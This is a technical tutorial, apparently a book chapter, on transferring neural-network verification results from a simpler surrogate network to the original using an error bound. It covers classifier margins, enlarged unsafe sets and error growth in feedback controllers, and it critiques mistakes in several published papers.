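When the tightened property fails, the verifier usually returns an input x′ at which the margin of g is 2τ or less. Running f on x′, which takes a single forward pass, shows whether this counterexample is genuine. If another class scores at least as high as the correct one, the counterexample is genuine, and f violates the original specification whether or not τ is valid. Otherwise, it is spurious.

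A spurious counterexample is not evidence that f is robust. In the third row of the table, the verifier might return x′ = 0.1, where g's margin of 0.152 is below the required 0.192. The margin of f there is 0.199, so the counterexample is spurious. But the region also contains −0.05, which f misclassifies.

Which counterexample a verifier returns depends on how it searches. Li and colleagues' algorithm for piecewise-linear networks takes one activation pattern at a time, minimises the margin over the inputs that produce it, and stops at the first violation. It therefore returns the worst input for that pattern, but an input with another pattern may be worse. Minimising the margin over the whole region usually gives a better candidate, although the worst input for g may not be the worst for f.

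A spurious counterexample x′ can still be useful. By the lemma, the margin of f at x′ is at most 4τ, so if τ is small, x′ may be close to a decision boundary of f. Because the original network is smooth, a gradient search can start from x′ and look for a lower margin of f within the region. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) points out that a failed search is inconclusive, since it may mean that the network is robust or that the search missed something.

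Running f also tests τ. By the lemma, the margins of f and g at x′ differ by at most 2τ. If they differ by more than 2τ plus rounding error, then τ is wrong or the code has a bug, and earlier certificates that used the same τ are suspect. Passing the test at a few inputs does not prove that τ is valid over the rest of the region.

For a guarantee about the deployed network, the version to run is the floating-point one, f̂. A margin very close to zero could have a different sign in real arithmetic, but the guarantee concerns the deployed network's answer.

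### Writing the requirement into a query

The margin involves a maximum over the rivals, but the verifier doesn't need to represent it. A lead of more than 2τ over the best rival is the same as a lead of more than 2τ over each rival separately:

g_c(x) − g_j(x) > 2τ for every j ≠ c

Each of these conditions is linear in the scores. Murray also checks each competing class separately. With ten classes, this takes nine queries, or one query for an input at which any of the nine conditions fails.

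One way to pose the query is to change the last layer of g. If h is the output of the last hidden layer and the scores are W·h + b, a new last layer can compute one value per rival:

d_j = (w_c − w_j)·h + b_c − b_j − 2τ

where w_c and w_j are rows of W. The property is now that every d_j is positive. The new layer is still linear and has one output fewer than the old one, so any verifier that accepted g will accept the modified network. Bounding methods also tend to do better on these differences than on separate scores, because contributions from h that the two scores share cancel inside the layer.

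A smaller edit is to lower the bias of the correct class c by 2τ and check, as usual, whether c has the highest score throughout the region. Suppose g gives three classes scores of 4.0, 3.1 and 2.0 at some input, and the first is correct. With τ = 0.3 the scores become 3.4, 3.1 and 2.0, and the first class still has the highest score. With τ = 0.5 they become 3.0, 3.1 and 2.0, so this input is a counterexample to the tightened property. The edit depends on which class is correct, so a ten-class network needs ten versions of the bias vector. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* achieves a similar effect during training by adding √2·L·r to every score except that of the correct class, so that the network learns to score the correct class higher than the others by at least that much.

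The network can also stay unchanged if the verifier accepts constants in its output constraints. In a file that describes counterexamples, the condition "some rival scores at least g_c" becomes "some rival scores at least g_c − 2τ". A lead of exactly 2τ then correctly counts as a counterexample. Any linear condition on the outputs can be adjusted similarly, by an amount that depends on its coefficients.

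Some verifiers return a lower bound L_g on the margin Φ_g instead of a yes or no. Their query needs no change, because one can compare L_g with 2τ afterwards and reuse the same L_g if a better τ becomes available. But many tools stop as soon as they have proved the margin positive, so their query must include the threshold 2τ. Otherwise, if such a tool stops at L_g = 0.01 and 2τ is 0.192, the run doesn't certify f, even though Φ_g may be well above 0.192.

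The allowance must also cover rounding and solver error. With ρ for rounding in the deployed network and η for the solver's error in bounding the margin, the requirement becomes

Φ_g > 2(τ + ρ) + η

The rounding bound counts twice because it applies to each score, whereas the solver bounds the margin as a single quantity. The number should be rounded up when it is written to a file. Editing the bias in float32 can have no effect. Near one million, consecutive float32 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so subtracting 0.02 from a bias of that size changes nothing, and the verifier would prove the original property instead of the tightened one.

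### Raw scores and probabilities

Many classifiers turn their raw scores y into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_k = e^(y_k) / (e^(y_1) + … + e^(y_n))

Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so it does not change the predicted class. For a property about the predicted class, the margin requirement should apply to the raw scores. Softmax is a smooth function, and including it in g would bring back the kind of nonlinearity that the surrogate is meant to avoid.

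Working with probabilities would also make the requirement harder to meet. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that the distance between two softmax outputs is at most half the distance between their score vectors, in every p-norm with p ≥ 1. (Many earlier papers used a constant of 1.) If every raw score changes by at most τ, every probability changes by at most τ/2, so the lemma requires a probability margin above τ. With two classes, a score margin of m corresponds to a probability margin of tanh(m/2), so m must exceed 2·artanh(τ), which is always more than the 2τ required when working with raw scores. For τ = 0.5 the difference is small, 1.10 instead of 1.00. For τ ≥ 1 the probability requirement is impossible to meet, since no probability margin exceeds 1, while a raw-score margin above 2τ may be easy to achieve.

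Some properties do concern the probabilities themselves, for instance that the correct class always has a probability of at least 0.9. By Nair's constant, it is sufficient that this class has a probability of at least 0.9 + τ/2 on the surrogate. If the classifier multiplies its scores by a constant λ before applying softmax, the allowance of τ/2 becomes λτ/2. No smaller constant works at every input, but the allowance is larger than necessary near 0.9, because the probabilities change more slowly there than in the worst case for the maximum norm, which occurs when a class has a probability of one half.

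The odds of the correct class, p_c/(1 − p_c), give a sharper condition. They equal e^(y_c) divided by the sum of e^(y_j) over the other classes. If every score changes by at most τ, the numerator falls by at most a factor of e^τ and the denominator rises by at most the same factor, so the odds fall by at most a factor of e^(2τ). A probability of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9, so odds of at least 9·e^(2τ) on g guarantee a probability of at least 0.9 after the change.

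| τ | Probability needed on g, from Nair's constant | Probability needed on g, from the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.950 | 0.917 |
| 0.2 | 1.000 (impossible) | 0.931 |
| 0.3 | 1.050 (impossible) | 0.943 |

Zhao gives a condition of the same form for classifiers that add random noise to their scores. A change in the input can multiply or divide each expected score by up to e^ε, apart from a small additive term, so the leading class's expected score must exceed that of every other class by a factor of e^(2ε).

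The odds still contain exponentials, which an exact piecewise-linear verifier cannot handle, but a larger margin on the raw scores can replace them. If the correct class leads each of its n − 1 rivals by at least M, its odds are at least e^M/(n − 1). For ten classes, a lead of ln 81 ≈ 4.39 in f guarantees odds of at least 9, so proving a lead of 4.39 + 2τ in g is enough. The bound is exact when all nine rivals tie for second place. If one rival is close and the others are far behind, a lead of about ln 9 ≈ 2.20 in f would be enough, and the query requires nearly twice that before adding the allowance for τ.

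## Enlarging the unsafe set

A margin requirement works for classifiers, where one class is correct. Many other networks output quantities, such as a temperature or a steering angle, and their specifications usually describe outputs that must never occur. These outputs form the unsafe set, U. The tightened specification requires the surrogate to avoid U and every point within τ of it.

### Reachable sets and Minkowski sums

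The reachable output set of f contains every output that f can produce from an input in C:

Y_f = {f(x) : x in C}

Y_g is the corresponding set for the surrogate. Xiang and Shao call f safe if Y_f and U do not intersect. To prove this, it is enough to show that a larger set containing Y_f does not intersect U, as *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2017) points out.

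The Minkowski sum of two sets A and B adds every point of A to every point of B:

A ⊕ B = {a + b : a in A, b in B}

The Minkowski sum A ⊕ B is the set of all sums of a point in A and a point in B. For example, [0, 1] ⊕ [−0.1, 0.1] = [−0.1, 1.1]. B_τ is the set of all vectors with norm at most τ. With two outputs, it is a disc of radius τ in the Euclidean norm and a square with side length 2τ in the maximum norm. The enlarged unsafe set is U ⊕ B_τ.

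If Y_g misses U ⊕ B_τ, then Y_f misses U. To prove this, suppose instead that f(x) is in U for some x in C. Then

g(x) = f(x) + (g(x) − f(x))

The first term is in U. The bracket has norm at most τ, so it is in B_τ. So g(x) is in U ⊕ B_τ, which contradicts the assumption.

The proof doesn't depend on the shape of U, which can be curved, unbounded or in several pieces. If τ is all we know about the gap, no smaller enlargement is safe, because f(x) could equal an unsafe point u whenever g(x) lies within τ of u.

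### Equivalent forms

The same requirement can be written without enlarging U. Let S be the safe set, meaning all outputs outside U, and let S ⊖ B_τ contain the points that stay in S whichever vector from B_τ we add to them. These three conditions are equivalent:

- Y_g misses U ⊕ B_τ (grow the unsafe set).
- Y_g ⊕ B_τ misses U (grow the reachable set).
- Y_g lies inside S ⊖ B_τ (shrink the safe set).

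Each condition fails exactly when some x in C and some e in B_τ make g(x) + e unsafe. For the first condition, this holds because B_τ contains −e whenever it contains e.

All three forms appear in the literature. Xiang and Shao grow the unsafe set in their work on compressed ReLU networks. Girard (2010), in *Controller Synthesis for Safety and Reachability via Approximate Bisimulation*, shrinks the safe set. The surrogate is a simplified model of a control system, not a neural network, and Girard proves that a controller that keeps the model inside the shrunken set can be turned into one that keeps the real system inside the original set. Xiang and Shao (2023), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems*, grow the reachable set of a smaller ReLU controller. They define ρ as the largest distance between the two networks' outputs and grow the set by ρ/2, but this is wrong because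 the radius has to be ρ. For example, if f always outputs 1 and g always outputs 0, then ρ = 1, and growing {0} by 1/2 doesn't reach 1.

One can also state the condition as a distance. *Approximate Bisimulation and Discretization of Hybrid CSP* (2016), a paper on models that mix continuous and discrete behaviour, concludes that a system is safe if its approximation stays more than the error bound away from the unsafe set. This form is useful when τ may still improve, because the distance from Y_g to U has to be computed only once.

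Some specifications also require the output to enter a target set. The target must then shrink by the error while the unsafe set grows, as in *A New Simulation Metric to Determine Safe Environments and Controllers* (2019).

Enlarging the unsafe set can stop a complete verifier from proving a property that f satisfies, but only if f meets that property with a clearance of 2τ or less. If every output of f is more than 2τ from U, then every output of g is more than τ from U, and the verifier will prove the tightened property. Girard has a matching result for controllers. The method permits at least every action that the best controller for a safe set shrunk by twice the error would permit.

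The surrogate can also show that the original system is unsafe, if it produces an output for which every point within τ lies in U. *Order-Reduction Abstractions for Safety Verification of High-Dimensional Linear Systems* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2016) includes a test of this kind for linear systems and their reduced models. However, its general statement of the test mistakenly declares the original unsafe if the reduced model's outputs intersect the enlarged safe set, which happens in practically every safe system. The correct condition is that the outputs leave the enlarged safe set.

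### Moving a linear constraint

Suppose f must satisfy a·y ≤ b, where y is the output vector and a is a vector of fixed coefficients. If y changes by e, the left side changes by a·e, so we need to know how large a·e can get when the norm of e is at most τ.

In the maximum norm, each coordinate of e is at most τ in size. The worst case gives every coordinate the full size τ and the sign of the matching coefficient, so a·e reaches τ times the sum of the absolute coefficients. In the Euclidean norm, the worst e points in the direction of a, and a·e reaches τ times the length of a. Both are cases of a general rule. If τ is measured in the p-norm, the tightened constraint on g is

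a·y ≤ b − τ·‖a‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The q-norm is called the dual of the p-norm. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) uses the same fact to bound a linear function over a ball of network inputs.

Take the condition 3y₁ − 4y₂ ≤ 2 with τ = 0.1.

| Norm in which τ = 0.1 | Dual norm of (3, −4) | Tightened condition on g |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 3 + 4 = 7 | 3y₁ − 4y₂ ≤ 1.3 |
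| Euclidean | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 3y₁ − 4y₂ ≤ 1.5 |
| Sum of absolute errors | max(3, 4) = 4 | 3y₁ − 4y₂ ≤ 1.6 |

(Comparing two class scores is the case a = (1, −1), whose dual norms are 2, √2 and 1.)

The correction depends on the constraint's coefficients. A common mistake is to subtract only τ, which here would give 1.9 and an invalid proof. Multiplying the whole constraint by ten also multiplies the correction by ten, so the rule gives the same answer however the constraint is scaled.

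The rule is exact for a single linear constraint. If the unsafe set is the half-space a·y > b, its enlargement is the half-space a·y > b − τ·‖a‖_q.

### Unsafe sets with corners

If the safe set S has several faces, given by constraints a_i·y ≤ b_i, then shrinking S means tightening each constraint by τ·‖a_i‖_q. This is still exact, because a point stays in S under every error only if it satisfies each constraint under every error.

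Suppose the unsafe set U has several faces, so that an output is unsafe if it satisfies all of the constraints a_i·y ≤ b_i. The obvious approach is to move every face outward by replacing b_i with b_i + τ·‖a_i‖_q, as Tran and colleagues do for their linear systems. This is sound, since every point of U ⊕ B_τ satisfies all the loosened constraints. But near a corner, points far from U can satisfy them too.

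*2D Minkowski Sums* (Wein, Baram and colleagues), the manual for part of the geometry library CGAL, describes the exact enlargement of a convex polygon by a disc. Each edge moves outward by the radius, and a circular arc around each corner joins the moved edges. Extending the moved edges until they meet replaces each arc with a pointed tip.

Graphics software draws the same shape when it outlines a path with sharp joins. W3C's *Painting*, a chapter of the SVG standard for web graphics, gives a formula for the shape's length. By this formula, an outline of width 2τ around a corner with angle θ has its tip τ/sin(θ/2) from the corner.

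| Angle of the corner | Distance to the tip | Distance to the true boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1.41τ | τ |
| 60° | 2.00τ | τ |
| 30° | 3.86τ | τ |
| 10° | 11.47τ | τ |

Suppose the unsafe set is a 30-degree wedge with its corner at (0, 0), pointing to the right, and τ = 0.1 in the Euclidean norm. A surrogate output of (0.3, 0) is 0.3 from the nearest unsafe point, three times as far as necessary. But moving each edge outward by 0.1 shifts the corner to (0.386, 0), so the enlarged set contains the output and the proof fails.

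A simple fix is to add the constraint y₁ ≤ 0 to the description of U, which doesn't change U because every point of the wedge already satisfies it. Moving this constraint outward along with the others gives y₁ ≤ 0.1, which cuts off the tip of the enlarged set and lets the output (0.3, 0) pass. The enlarged set now has two blunter corners, each 1.26τ from the corner of U. Adding more redundant constraints would bring its boundary closer to the arc.

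The cut has to leave the whole arc in place. By default, SVG bevels very sharp corners, joining the ends of the moved edges with a straight line. A bevel would be unsound here because, for the 30-degree wedge, the line passes only 0.26τ from the corner and removes points within τ of U.

In the maximum norm, the moved edges of the same wedge meet even further out, at 4.73τ. The true enlargement now has a flat end at distance τ, so adding the constraint y₁ ≤ 0 makes the description exact at this corner. With three or more outputs, the Minkowski sum can have slanted faces that belong to neither U nor the cube B_τ, so adding the cube's face directions may not be enough.

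For a maximum-norm τ, enlarging the reachable set instead of U avoids the excess completely. The surrogate gets one extra input e_k for each output, ranging over [−τ, τ], and the network outputs g_k(x) + e_k. U stays unchanged. The verifier then searches directly for an x and an allowed error that together reach U, which is the exact condition. (In a ReLU network, the hidden layers can carry the extra value as e_k + τ, which the ReLUs don't change because it is never negative, and the last layer subtracts τ.) The larger input space may slow the verifier down. If U has only a few sharp corners, redundant constraints are probably the better choice.

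### Combining constraints with "and" and "or"

Enlarging a union is the same as enlarging its parts:

(U₁ ∪ U₂) ⊕ B_τ = (U₁ ⊕ B_τ) ∪ (U₂ ⊕ B_τ)

A point is within τ of a union of sets exactly when it is within τ of at least one of them. Wein and colleagues use this to enlarge non-convex polygons: they cut each polygon into convex pieces, enlarge each piece and combine the results. Similarly, if a specification calls an output unsafe when it meets condition A or condition B, we can enlarge the set for each condition separately, and their union is exactly the enlarged unsafe set.

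For intersections, the equality becomes an inclusion:

(U₁ ∩ U₂) ⊕ B_τ ⊆ (U₁ ⊕ B_τ) ∩ (U₂ ⊕ B_τ)

A point can be close to U₁ and close to U₂ without being close to any point in both, as in the tip of the wedge. The original set can even be empty. For example, no number satisfies both y ≤ 0 and y ≥ 0.1, but loosening the conditions by τ = 0.1 gives y ≤ 0.1 and y ≥ 0, which every number from 0 to 0.1 satisfies. A surrogate output of 0.05 would then count as a counterexample to a property that no network can violate.

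For safe sets, by contrast, tightening each part separately is exact when the parts are joined by "and" but can be too strict when they are joined by "or". If outputs are safe when y ≤ 1 or y ≥ 1, every output is safe. Tightening the two parts separately with τ = 0.1 gives y ≤ 0.9 or y ≥ 1.1, which excludes the outputs between 0.9 and 1.1. A specification whose safe set contains an "or" is worth rewriting as an unsafe set before tightening.

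Shrinking doesn't always undo enlarging. If the unsafe outputs are [0, 1] and [1.1, 2], enlarging them by 0.1 gives the single interval [−0.1, 2.1], and shrinking that by 0.1 gives [0, 2], which no longer has the safe gap between 1 and 1.1. When a better τ becomes available, the enlargement should start again from the original U.

### A separate bound for each output

A single τ treats all outputs alike, which makes little sense if one is a pressure and another is a temperature. Many gap analyses can produce a bound τ_k for each output k. The possible errors then form a box instead of a ball, and a·e is at most

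|a₁|·τ₁ + |a₂|·τ₂ + … + |a_n|·τ_n

Tran and colleagues use this sum to move the faces of polytopes. When all the τ_k are equal, it reduces to the maximum-norm rule.

Suppose the surrogate's pressure is off by at most 0.02 bar and its temperature by at most 0.5 degrees. With the box, the condition "pressure is at most 3" becomes "pressure is at most 2.98". The smallest Euclidean ball that contains the box has a radius of about 0.5, so using the ball would lower the limit to 2.50. Tran and colleagues note that a box is never more conservative than a ball that contains it.

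A ball that comes directly from the gap analysis can give a smaller correction than a box. If the analysis proves a Euclidean bound of 0.1, each output is off by at most 0.1, but a box with these limits also contains the error (0.1, 0.1), which has length 0.141 and can't occur. For the condition y₁ + y₂ ≤ b, the ball requires a correction of 0.141 and the box requires 0.2. If both kinds of bound are available, both are valid, so we can use the smaller correction for each constraint.

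The error bounds can also differ by direction. If f_k(x) − g_k(x) always lies between −l_k and u_k, an upper limit on output k must fall by u_k, and a lower limit must rise by l_k. The set of errors is then no longer symmetric, so its sign matters. If E contains every possible value of f(x) − g(x), the reachable set grows by E, but the unsafe set grows by −E.

### A regression example

Suppose a network sets the flow of a pump, in litres per minute, from one input x between 0 and 2:

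f(x) = 3·tanh(x) − 2·tanh(x − 1)

The flow must stay in the interval [1, 3]. Schwartz and colleagues call this kind of task range verification. The unsafe set is the union of y < 1 and y > 3, so moving both limits inward enlarges it exactly.

The surrogate replaces tanh with straight lines between its points at the integers, as in the one-neuron example, with an error of at most 0.0962 per neuron. The output layer multiplies the two errors by 3 and 2, which gives

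τ = (3 + 2) × 0.0962 ≈ 0.481

The permitted interval for g is therefore [1.481, 2.519]. (It would be empty if τ were above 1.) Since g is piecewise linear with corners at 0, 1 and 2, it's enough to evaluate it at those points. Its values there are 1.523, 2.285 and 1.369, so g ranges over [1.369, 2.285]. The upper limit holds, but the lower limit fails at x = 2, so the result is inconclusive. f(2) is also 1.369, so this counterexample is spurious.

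Taking the direction of the errors into account settles the question. For positive arguments tanh lies on or above its straight-line approximation, and for negative arguments it lies on or below it. The first neuron's argument is never negative, so its contribution to f − g is between 0 and 3 × 0.0962 ≈ 0.289. The second neuron's argument, x − 1, takes both signs, so its contribution is between −0.192 and 0.192. Adding these gives

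−0.192 ≤ f(x) − g(x) ≤ 0.481

Now the lower limit rises only to 1.192, and the permitted interval for g is [1.192, 2.519]. This interval contains the reachable set of g, [1.369, 2.285], which proves that the flow stays between 1 and 3. Enlarging the reachable set by the same errors gives a tighter bound, showing that the flow always lies in [1.177, 2.766]. The true range of f is about [1.369, 2.397].

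## Controllers in a feedback loop

The pump example involves a single pass through the network, but a controller runs repeatedly. Each output moves a machine into a new state, which becomes the controller's next input. The specification usually limits the states, such as the distance between two cars, while τ limits only the difference between the two controllers' outputs.

Write x_k for the state after k steps and F for the machine's response to a state and a control action. With the original controller in the loop,

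x_(k+1) = F(x_k, f(x_k))

With the surrogate in the loop, the machine starts in the same state but goes through different states z_k:

z_(k+1) = F(z_k, g(z_k))

The transfer argument compares f and g at the same input. After the first step they no longer receive the same input, so a fixed enlargement of the unsafe set can fail.

### How the error grows

Suppose the machine follows x_(k+1) = 1.05·x_k + 0.1·u_k, where u_k is the control action, and starts at 0. Let the surrogate g always output 0 and the original controller f always output 0.01, so τ = 0.01. States of 0.1 or more are unsafe. Enlarging the unsafe set by τ lowers the limit to 0.09. The surrogate loop stays at 0 and never reaches this limit, but the original loop passes 0.1 at step 37 and reaches 0.209 at step 50.

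To find a sufficient enlargement, let e_k bound the distance between x_k and z_k. As with the layers of a network, we introduce an intermediate value, here F(z_k, f(z_k)), the state that the original controller would produce from the surrogate loop's current state.

- From x_(k+1) to the intermediate state, the controller and the machine are the same and only the starting state differs. The distance is at most a·e_k, where a is the most that one step of the original loop can stretch the distance between two states.
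- From the intermediate state to z_(k+1), the starting state is the same and the actions differ by at most τ. The distance is at most b·τ, where b is the largest change in the next state per unit of change in the action.

Adding the two gives

e_(k+1) ≤ a·e_k + b·τ

Both loops start in the same state, so e_0 = 0 and

e_k ≤ b·τ·(1 + a + a² + … + a^(k−1))

The table shows this bound for b = 0.1 and τ = 0.01.

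| Steps | a = 0.9 | a = 1 | a = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0065 | 0.010 | 0.0126 |
| 50 | 0.0099 | 0.050 | 0.209 |
| 300 | 0.0100 | 0.300 | about 45,000 |

If a is below 1, the bound never exceeds b·τ/(1 − a), which is 0.01 here. If a is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with the number of steps. The constant controllers above reach the bound of 0.209 at step 50, so no smaller bound is valid in general for a = 1.05.

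The factor a has to include the controller's response to a shifted state. In the example, the machine alone multiplies any shift by 1.05. With a controller of slope −1.5, a shift of 1 in the state changes the action by −1.5, which changes the next state by −0.15 and reduces a to 0.9. If that controller is a tanh curve, it flattens for large inputs and a rises back to 1.05 there, so a single a for the whole region must be 1.05.

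A cruder calculation adds the absolute sensitivities of the machine and the controller, which gives a = 1.05 + 0.15 = 1.2. This value is also valid, but it doesn't account for how the controller counteracts the shift, so the bound after 50 steps is 45.5 instead of 0.209.

We can also use F(x_k, g(x_k)) as the intermediate state. Then a describes the surrogate loop, which may be easier to analyse because g is piecewise linear.

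### Two places to put the error

One way to use the recursion is to leave the surrogate loop unchanged, compute the set of states it can reach at each step k, and check that this set does not intersect the unsafe set enlarged by e_k. Each time step then has its own tightened specification.

The other way is to leave the unsafe set unchanged and add the error to the control action at every step:

z_(k+1) = F(z_k, g(z_k) + d_k), where |d_k| ≤ τ

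The verifier has to allow for every possible sequence of errors d_k. This is sound by induction. If the computed set at step k contains x_k, then f(x_k) equals g(x_k) plus some allowed error, so the computed set at step k + 1 contains x_(k+1).

Adding the error to the action requires no growth factor, because the verifier's model of the machine carries each error forward. It can also benefit from regions where errors shrink, as they do where the tanh controller is steep, even though they grow where it is flat. But most tools approximate the reachable set at each step, and widening this set with the error usually makes later approximations looser.

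Both methods need a τ that holds at every state where the proof compares the controllers, but those states depend on τ. To avoid this circularity, one can choose a large region, prove that τ holds throughout it, run the analysis, and check that the computed sets (including any enlargement) stay inside it.

*Bridging Dimensions* (Geng, Baldauf and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on controllers that act on camera images. Its surrogates are small networks that imitate the image controller but take physical variables, such as angle and speed, as inputs. The table shows the share of safe starting regions, as determined by simulation, that each method verified. The "trajectory" method enlarges the reachable states by a bound on the distance between the two loops, and the "action" method adds a bound on the control error at every step.

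| System | One surrogate, trajectory | One surrogate, action | Several surrogates, trajectory | Several surrogates, action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 46.6% | 6.0% | 79.4% | 40.5% |
| Mountain car | 72.2% | 10.5% | 72.1% | 26.6% |
| Cart-pole | 72.3% | 65.5% | 74.5% | 72.4% |

The trajectory method did better almost everywhere, but this doesn't show that it would do better in a proof. Geng and colleagues based their trajectory bounds on how far the two loops drifted apart in simulation. A bound from the recursion has to allow for the worst growth at every step and could be far larger.

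Their bounds are also statistical. In each region they ran 60 simulations and, for 95% confidence, took the 58th smallest difference as the bound. Two of the 60 observed differences can therefore exceed the bound, so it can't serve as τ.

### The cruise-control study

In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems*, Xiang and Shao add the surrogate error to the control action. Their controller computes a car's acceleration from its set speed, its target time gap, its current speed, and the distance and relative speed of the car ahead. The controller has five hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons each, and the surrogate has two hidden layers of five neurons each. Both networks are piecewise linear, so the surrogate's only advantage is its smaller size.

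The gap bound of 1.0234, in units of the acceleration command, is large, since the car ahead makes an emergency stop with a command of size 2. The cars start 83 to 86 metres apart at about 30 metres per second, and the controller acts every 0.01 seconds for three seconds, or 300 steps. At each step, the algorithm computes the surrogate's possible outputs, enlarges this set, and passes it to CORA, a tool that bounds the cars' motion until the next step.

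Computing the reachable set took 12.355 seconds with the original controller and 1.099 seconds with the surrogate, about 11 times faster. Xiang and Shao treat computing the gap bound as a one-time offline step and don't report how long it took. Their algorithm takes the bound as given and doesn't check that the states stay in the region where it holds.

This is also the algorithm that mistakenly enlarges the control set by half the gap bound, here 0.5117, instead of the full bound. In a feedback loop, this mistake can produce a false proof about the machine's motion. With the earlier pair of constant controllers, f = 1 and g = 0, the algorithm allows only actions up to 0.5. If the action is a vehicle's speed in metres per second, the original controller moves the vehicle 3 metres in three seconds, but the algorithm's proof wrongly limits the distance to 1.5 metres.

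The error is in both the conference version from December 2022 and Xiang and Shao's preprint from January 2023. The two versions contain the same formula and algorithm, and the proof in both only cites the definition. Half the bound would be enough if f − g always lay between 0 and 1.0234 and the algorithm first raised the surrogate's output by 0.5117 to centre the error, but the algorithm has no such step.

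The mistake probably doesn't change the verdict in this study. In the paper's car model, raising the acceleration command by one unit for three seconds moves the car about 3.25 metres further, ignoring friction and the controller's reaction. Using the full bound would therefore extend the range of possible distances by roughly 1.7 metres at each end. The required distance at the starting speed is about 52 metres, and the initial distance is around 30 metres more than that.

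The plots also show that the reachable distances computed with the surrogate contain those computed with the original controller. This supports the result, but the check requires the slow computation that the surrogate is supposed to replace.

### Enlargements that hold for all time

When a is below 1, one fixed enlargement is enough for every time step. Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, give a general way to find one. They look for a function V(x, z) of the original system's state x and the simplified system's state z, with two properties:

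- V is at least as large as the distance between the two systems' outputs.
- However the original system moves, the simplified system has a matching move after which V is no larger than before.

The initial value of V then bounds the distance between the outputs at all later times. They call V a simulation function. In the example with a = 0.9, V can be the larger of |x − z| and 0.01. If V equals v, the next distance is at most 0.9v + 0.001, which is no more than v whenever v is at least 0.01. The simplified system then only has to stay more than 0.01 away from the unsafe set.

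The smallest error that such a matching can guarantee is a measure of how different the two systems are, which Girard and Pappas call a simulation metric. Any simulation function gives an upper bound on it. (They also define a stricter, two-way version, the bisimulation metric. Xiang and Shao use the related term "approximate bisimulation" for their merged-network comparison, but that covers a single pass through a network, so it gives a τ and not a bound on the states.)

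Girard and Pappas tested the approach on a linear system with 100 variables and two simplified linear models of it, using no neural networks. The full system is unstable in six dimensions, where errors would grow without limit. Both simplified models keep those six dimensions, so the approximation error comes only from the stable part, and a fixed enlargement works even though the full system is unstable.

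Computing the full system's reachable set took 51 seconds. The six-dimensional model took less than a second, but its result was inconclusive. The ten-dimensional model took about four seconds and proved the system safe. Unlike the cruise-control timings, these include the time to compute the error bound.

Fixed error bounds usually require some form of stability. *Compositional Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis for Continuous-Time Systems* (2016) assumes incremental input-to-state stability, which roughly means that trajectories with similar inputs move closer together until only the effect of the input difference remains. Even then, the error bound usually settles at a positive value, which is a problem for conditions that must become exact at an equilibrium.

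For systems that move continuously, the recursion becomes a limit on how fast the distance between the two loops can grow. If c is the rate at which the original loop stretches distances and ℓ is the effect of the action on the rate of change of the state, the distance after time t is at most

ℓ·τ·(exp(c·t) − 1)/c

A negative c corresponds to a < 1. With ℓ = 1 and τ = 0.19, the bound over ten seconds is 0.19 if c = −1, 1.9 if c = 0 and 56 if c = 0.5.

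*Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (Ajeyemi, Jafarpour and Dall'Anese, 2025) enlarges reachable sets by a time-varying bound of this kind to determine whether a system reaches its target or gets stuck at the edge of an obstacle. The original controller is a safety filter that solves an optimisation problem at every instant to avoid the obstacle, and the surrogate is a ReLU network. For 12 starting sets, computing the surrogate's reachable sets took about 2.15 seconds, and enlarging them took another 0.02 seconds.

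They describe the result as rigorous, but it has two gaps. Their value of τ, 0.19, is the largest error on 99,472 training points, so the true maximum error may be larger. They also take c from the slope of linear bounds around the network instead of the slope of the network itself, which can understate how fast trajectories separate. For instance, on [−1, 1] the function N(x) = x lies between the constants −1 and 1. These bounds have slope 0, so they give c = 0. But if the state changes at rate N(x), the distance between two trajectories grows exponentially at rate c = 1.

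### Replacing the machine's dynamics

Sometimes the machine is harder to analyze than the controller. In *Neural Abstractions*, Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023) replace a nonlinear differential equation with a ReLU network plus a disturbance that can take any value up to τ at every instant. If τ bounds the gap between the network and the equation at every state in the region, every trajectory of the original equation is also a trajectory of the surrogate for some choice of disturbance, so a proof that the surrogate is safe carries over to the original.

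This works even when no finite growth factor exists. For example, the square root function has infinite slope at zero, so an equation containing it can separate nearby trajectories arbitrarily fast. Abate and colleagues verified two models with infinite slopes in 19 and 59 seconds, while Flow*, an established tool for nonlinear systems, could not handle either.

On two ordinary models the surrogate was slower than Flow*, taking 215 seconds instead of 1.3 for a jet engine and 219 instead of 62 for a steam governor. On another model, Flow*'s error blew up before the end of the time horizon, and the surrogate succeeded in 308 seconds. The surrogates had at most 28 hidden neurons, and proving τ was the slowest part. Simpler surrogates, such as smaller networks, are easier to analyse but may be too coarse for the proof. *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction*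 (2023) examines this tension.

Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, made proving τ much faster. They divide the region into boxes, replace the original equation in each with a linear function plus a bounded error, and compare the network with this replacement. If the linear function is too inaccurate, they split the box. For a water tank model and a network with three layers of 64 neurons, this cut the proof time from 459 seconds to 0.56. They also certified a surrogate for a spacecraft model with seven variables in 95 seconds, while the earlier method hit its one-hour limit.

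Their compression experiment took much longer. It replaced a ReLU network that had learned the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, with a smaller surrogate. The original had five layers of 1,024 neurons and the surrogate had five layers of 128. Proving a gap bound of 0.6 took 89 hours and 13 minutes. That could be worthwhile if many later proofs reuse the bound, but if each proof saved 11 seconds, as in the cruise-control study, it would take about 29,000 proofs to make up the time. An error of 0.6 in the dynamics would also grow quickly in a chaotic system.

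Mathiesen and colleagues also tested a network that avoids the recursion by predicting 50 future states at once. They compared the whole predicted trajectory with the true one, so a single gap bound covered all 50 steps. In 163 seconds they proved that the error stays within 0.1 on 99.03% of the region, and they found 29 counterexamples elsewhere. The network's low mean squared error on validation data, 0.002, did not reveal these failures.

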